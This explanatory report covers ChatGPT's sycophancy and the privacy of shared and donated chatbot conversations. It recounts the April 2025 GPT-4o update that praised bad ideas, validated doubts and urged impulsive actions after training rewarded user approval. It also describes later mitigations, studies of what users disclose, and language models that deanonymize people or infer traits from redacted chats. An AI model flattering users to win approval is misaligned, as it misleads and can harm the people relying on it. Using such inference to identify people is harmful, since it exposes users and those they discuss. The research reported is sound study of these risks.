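There is less support for the idea that ChatGPT flatters vulnerable people in particular. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 766 volunteers. Replies to people with more symptoms of depression scored somewhat higher for uncritical agreement, but the difference did not persist after the researchers adjusted for topic, model and other factors. They describe the ratings as exploratory.

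### The April 2025 rollback

OpenAI had publicly admitted to a sycophancy problem half a year before the Post's article. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. In one case that Willison collected in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, ChatGPT praised a joke business idea, selling excrement on a stick, as genius. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on the night of April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

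OpenAI traced the problem to training. It has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because users sometimes favor agreeable replies, OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study also favored agreeable replies.

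Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. No test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release.

Gizmodo thought the shared chats probably predated OpenAI's attempts to fix sycophancy, which is only partly right. If they all date from the same fourteen months as the chats in the Post's companion articles, they could include GPT-4o before, during and after the April episode, along with other models of the time such as o3, but not GPT-5. The withdrawn update was in use for about five days of that period, so it can't account for much of the ten-to-one ratio unless people shared unusually many chats from those days. OpenAI's chief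 executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the sycophancy in a post quoted by Fortune, so going back one version may not have removed all of it.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test messages, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. The trials are better evidence than the test, since a model trained to lower a score should do well on a similar test. But OpenAI called the trial measurement preliminary and did not say how common sycophantic replies had been before.

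Outside research offers some support. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students and tested whether models gave more sycophantic advice when given a user profile based on that data. The profiles raised sycophancy by 45 percent in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 16 percent in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not significantly change it in GPT-5.1. This result concerns only the effect of knowing the user, so GPT-5.1 could still be too agreeable with everyone.

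OpenAI's claims for its latest models are harder to connect to the Post's finding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the evidence in its overview is mostly about respecting security boundaries and staying within authorized tasks, which a model could do while still flattering its users. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* (October 2026) that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting users when warranted. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users consider ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

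The evidence conflicts on whether sycophancy is growing across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, two with opposite leanings for each of their 30 tasks, to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear change over time. According to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Stanford study listed sycophancy among three weaknesses of language models that had grown. Neither result rules out a decline at OpenAI. Conlon and Schwardmann's method would also be a simple way to follow up on the Ford exchange, by asking a current ChatGPT model the question once as a critic of the company and once as an admirer and comparing the answers.

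## What people disclosed about themselves and others

Above the Law's *Washington Post Analysis Shows We Are Talking Too Much* reports that users in the Post's sample told ChatGPT about their mental health and medical problems and gave it personally identifiable information. They also asked it to draft letters and other documents, which tend to contain names and addresses. Independent coverage doesn't count these disclosures, so estimates of how common they were must come from other collections of conversations.

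Journalists who looked through other sets of shared chats, which probably overlap with the Post's, described the material in more detail. 404 Media found apparent texts of non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts, people trying to understand their relationship problems, and many requests for LinkedIn posts. Digital Digging considered most of the archived chats harmless. In one exception, a user in an authoritarian country asked for a story attacking the president. Another user had ChatGPT write much of an academic paper and later told it that the professor had graded the paper.

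Some of these confessions may be invented. A user who claimed to be a company's lawyer asked how to pay people as little as possible for land when they did not know its value. Digital Digging treated this as a real corporate strategy, but the user could have been a law student or a novelist. If the claim was true, the chat exposed the company's plans as well as the lawyer's own conduct.

### Identifying someone without a username

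Shared pages leave out the account name, but users often type direct identifiers themselves, such as a full name, an email address or a phone number. A CV pasted in for editing usually contains all of these. Mollaeefar and colleagues, who analyzed 100,342 shared chats from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, detected names 1,492 times. They also recorded 250 disclosures of passwords, access keys and similar credentials, which can let a stranger into an account even though they may not name anyone.

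Other details identify a person only in combination. For example, a user might say she is a 34-year-old woman in a city of 500,000, with a job that one resident in a thousand has. If about one resident in seventy is 34 and half of those are women, only three or four people are likely to fit. The true number depends on how the traits are related, but a rare illness or a street name would often reduce it to one. Digital Digging judged that context alone could reveal who had requested the story about the president.

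Language models make it much easier to identify people from what they write. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that extracts identifying details from a person's writing, searches for candidates and then reasons about the closest ones. In tests that included matching Reddit users across discussion groups, it found up to 68 percent of the correct matches, and nine in ten of its answers were right. The best method without a language model found almost none. The system needs other text by or about the same person, and a single shared chat usually contains fewer clues than a Reddit history. A long chat about a divorce might still reveal enough to identify the user, though a chat about a recipe probably wouldn't.

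Users also disclose information about other people. For example, someone who shares a chat about a sister's drinking reveals her problem as well as their own worry. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) calls this interdependent privacy and notes that friends and relatives may neither know about the disclosure nor consent to it. The sister can't delete the link, and her privacy depends on the user's decision even if the user fully understands the sharing window.

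### How much people disclose in private chats

Mollaeefar and colleagues found at least one privacy problem in 8 percent of the shared chats, and in 7 percent of those from ChatGPT. Three studies from 2026 include private chats, because participants donated their exported ChatGPT histories instead of choosing individual conversations.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 people in the United States and four European countries through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the messages for personal data as defined in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. This includes names, contact details, demographic and economic information, and more sensitive matters such as health and religion. They found personal data in 35 percent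 of conversations and 22 percent of turns (a turn is one message and its reply).

Information about family and friends was almost as common as information about location. Much of the disclosure had a practical purpose. More than half of the conversations about job searches or drafting emails contained personal data, a similar rate to conversations about health. People disclosed information in over 35 percent of turns when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18 to 20 percent when they used it as an assistant or adviser.

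In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) audited 1.24 million messages from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan recruited through the platform Clickworker. A language model found personal information in 34.5 percent of the messages. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, and nearly a fifth concerned lifestyle and habits. Only 2 percent of them, or about 0.7 percent of all messages, contained mainly personal identifiers.

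Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched 179,057 conversations for health information and found explicit disclosures in 21.31 percent. Their study and Zaman and Garimella's main analysis used the same recruitment platform, collected data in the same month and had the same number of participants from each country, 1,057 in total. The two studies almost certainly describe the same people, so neither independently confirms the other.

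| Study | Chats | Share with disclosures | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | shared, from three chatbots | 8% of conversations | private details that pose a privacy risk |
| Karnam and colleagues | donated, US and Europe | 35% of conversations, 22% of turns | personal data under the GDPR |
| Zaman and Garimella | donated, four countries in the Global South | 34.5% of messages | twenty kinds of personal information |
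| Zaman and Hoque | donated, apparently by the same people | 21.31% of conversations | health information, including age or job given as context |

### What the different rates mean

The similarity between 35 and 34.5 percent is a coincidence, since the units differ. The comparable figures are 22 percent of turns and 34.5 percent of messages, and part of that difference probably comes from the definitions. Zaman and Garimella instructed the model that categorized messages to assume users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. A question about mortgage rates could therefore count as a disclosure about the user's finances.

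The participants also differed. Karnam and colleagues deliberately chose established users, while Zaman and Garimella describe theirs as younger, more fluent in English and more comfortable with technology than the populations of their countries. Both groups were willing to hand over their chats for money, so the studies probably missed some people with the most to hide.

The health figure needs the most careful interpretation. In about four in ten of the conversations Zaman and Hoque included in it, the main disclosure was an age, gender or occupation given as context, and in another quarter it was something like diet, exercise or sleep. Their model also attributed any symptom to the user unless the user said otherwise. According to their risk scores, about 7 percent of all conversations contained something more serious, such as active symptoms, the name of a clinic or a stigmatized condition.

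The gap between 8 percent of shared chats and 35 percent of donated ones suggests that people avoid sharing their more revealing conversations. Length explains little of the gap, since the donated conversations averaged 6 turns, not much more than the shared ChatGPT conversations collected by Yan and colleagues. Errors by Mollaeefar and colleagues' classifier could explain much more. Privacy experts checked 200 of the shared chats and found problems in 100, including 31 of the 117 that the classifier had passed as clean. If the chats it passed contained problems at that rate throughout the collection, the true figure for shared chats would be about 31 percent, close to the figure for donated ones. This estimate is rough at best because the researchers stratified the sample.

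The evidence on health is firmer because the program flagged about as many health cases as the experts did. It recorded only 327 health disclosures in the whole collection, so at most 0.3 percent of shared chats contained one, whereas 7 percent of donated chats contained more serious health information. The countries and definitions differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap. People probably don't share most of their conversations about their health, which supports Mollaeefar and colleagues' view that shared chats understate disclosure, at least about health. If so, the Post's collection understates it too.

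### What redaction leaves behind

Zaman and Garimella also tested how much a language model could infer about people. They filtered out messages in which users explicitly gave their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked Llama 3.3, an openly available model, to guess age bracket, gender and country from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right cases and adds fewer wrong ones.

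| Trait | Llama 3.3 | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The model's score for country is less impressive than it looks, because it could identify many Brazilians by their Portuguese. Its errors followed stereotypes. It mistook nearly half of the women for men, often citing their technical questions, and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

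None of these guesses gives a name, but they are the kind of detail that narrowed a city to three or four people in the example above. Guesses about gender and country typically settled within the first 5 percent of a person's history. Zaman and Hoque report a median history of 427 messages, so 5 percent is about 21 messages, or roughly four shared chats of average length. A single redacted chat therefore reveals less than the test might suggest, although several from the same person could reveal a lot.

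### Telling a chatbot and publishing the chat

The rates for donated histories concern what people told ChatGPT, mostly in conversations that were never public. Telling a chatbot something still creates risks, because the company keeps a record. Stephen Embry, the lawyer who wrote the article in Above the Law, warns that chats could surface in divorce or employment cases, and notes that Sam Altman has acknowledged that OpenAI would have to comply with subpoenas. OpenAI also uses chats for training by default. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) cites research showing that people have trouble finding the setting that turns this off.

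ChatGPT can also carry facts from one conversation into another. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 entries in its saved memory and found that in more than 95 percent of cases the user had not explicitly asked it to remember anything. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", so they may have missed a few. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that three other chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and Chaton, sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records how people use a website.

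Publishing a chat lets employers, former partners and the police read it without a subpoena, and the user loses control of it once someone copies it. For the user who attacked a president, a record at OpenAI may be a tolerable risk, but a public page could be dangerous. The remedies also differ, since removing the search tick-box made shared chats harder to find but did not change what OpenAI stores, and turning off training does not affect a page already shared.

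Nezhad and colleagues tested a warning that appears before a user sends sensitive details. Ten computer science students did everyday tasks, such as drafting emails, in a simulated ChatGPT, using material that contained such details. Without the warning, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. They took more care when a panel highlighted names, addresses and similar details before they sent a message. The study was very small and the details were not the students' own, but a similar check could run when a user presses Share, as Mollaeefar and colleagues recommend.

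### Studying chats that people may not have meant to publish

Embry was sure that the Post had obtained the conversations legitimately, but felt uneasy because some users may not have realized that their conversations were public. Mollaeefar and colleagues acknowledge the same tension in their own work, but argue that the benefits, including greater awareness and better safeguards against accidental disclosure, outweigh the remaining risk to the people in the data.

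That argument is strongest for research on the exposure itself, because studying only people who agreed to take part can't show what strangers were able to read. It is weaker for general questions about how people use chatbots, which donated histories can answer with the users' consent. The three donation studies came out after the Post's analysis, so the newspaper could not have relied on them. Donation also raises an ethical problem, because donors can't consent for the other people they discuss, such as the sister with the drinking problem.

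The safeguards varied widely. Mollaeefar and colleagues replaced the identifying details they recognized with coded placeholders, analyzed the chats on their own machines and read only 200 of them by hand. They also chose not to publish any conversation text, even redacted. Yan and colleagues, who had ethics board approval, released their redacted conversations publicly. This lets other researchers check and reuse their work, but it also keeps in circulation the kind of clues that Zaman and Garimella's model used.

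Digital Digging withheld names, links and instructions for finding the chats, but it quoted some users word for word in their original languages while the archived pages were still online. Anyone with a copy of the collection could search for a quoted phrase and find the whole conversation. Zaman and Hoque replaced ages, cities and hospital names in their published examples with invented ones, even though their collection is private. Above the Law does not describe the Post's safeguards. A newspaper has less freedom than a research paper to invent details, but it can paraphrase, and it can ask permission from people who could be found from their chats.
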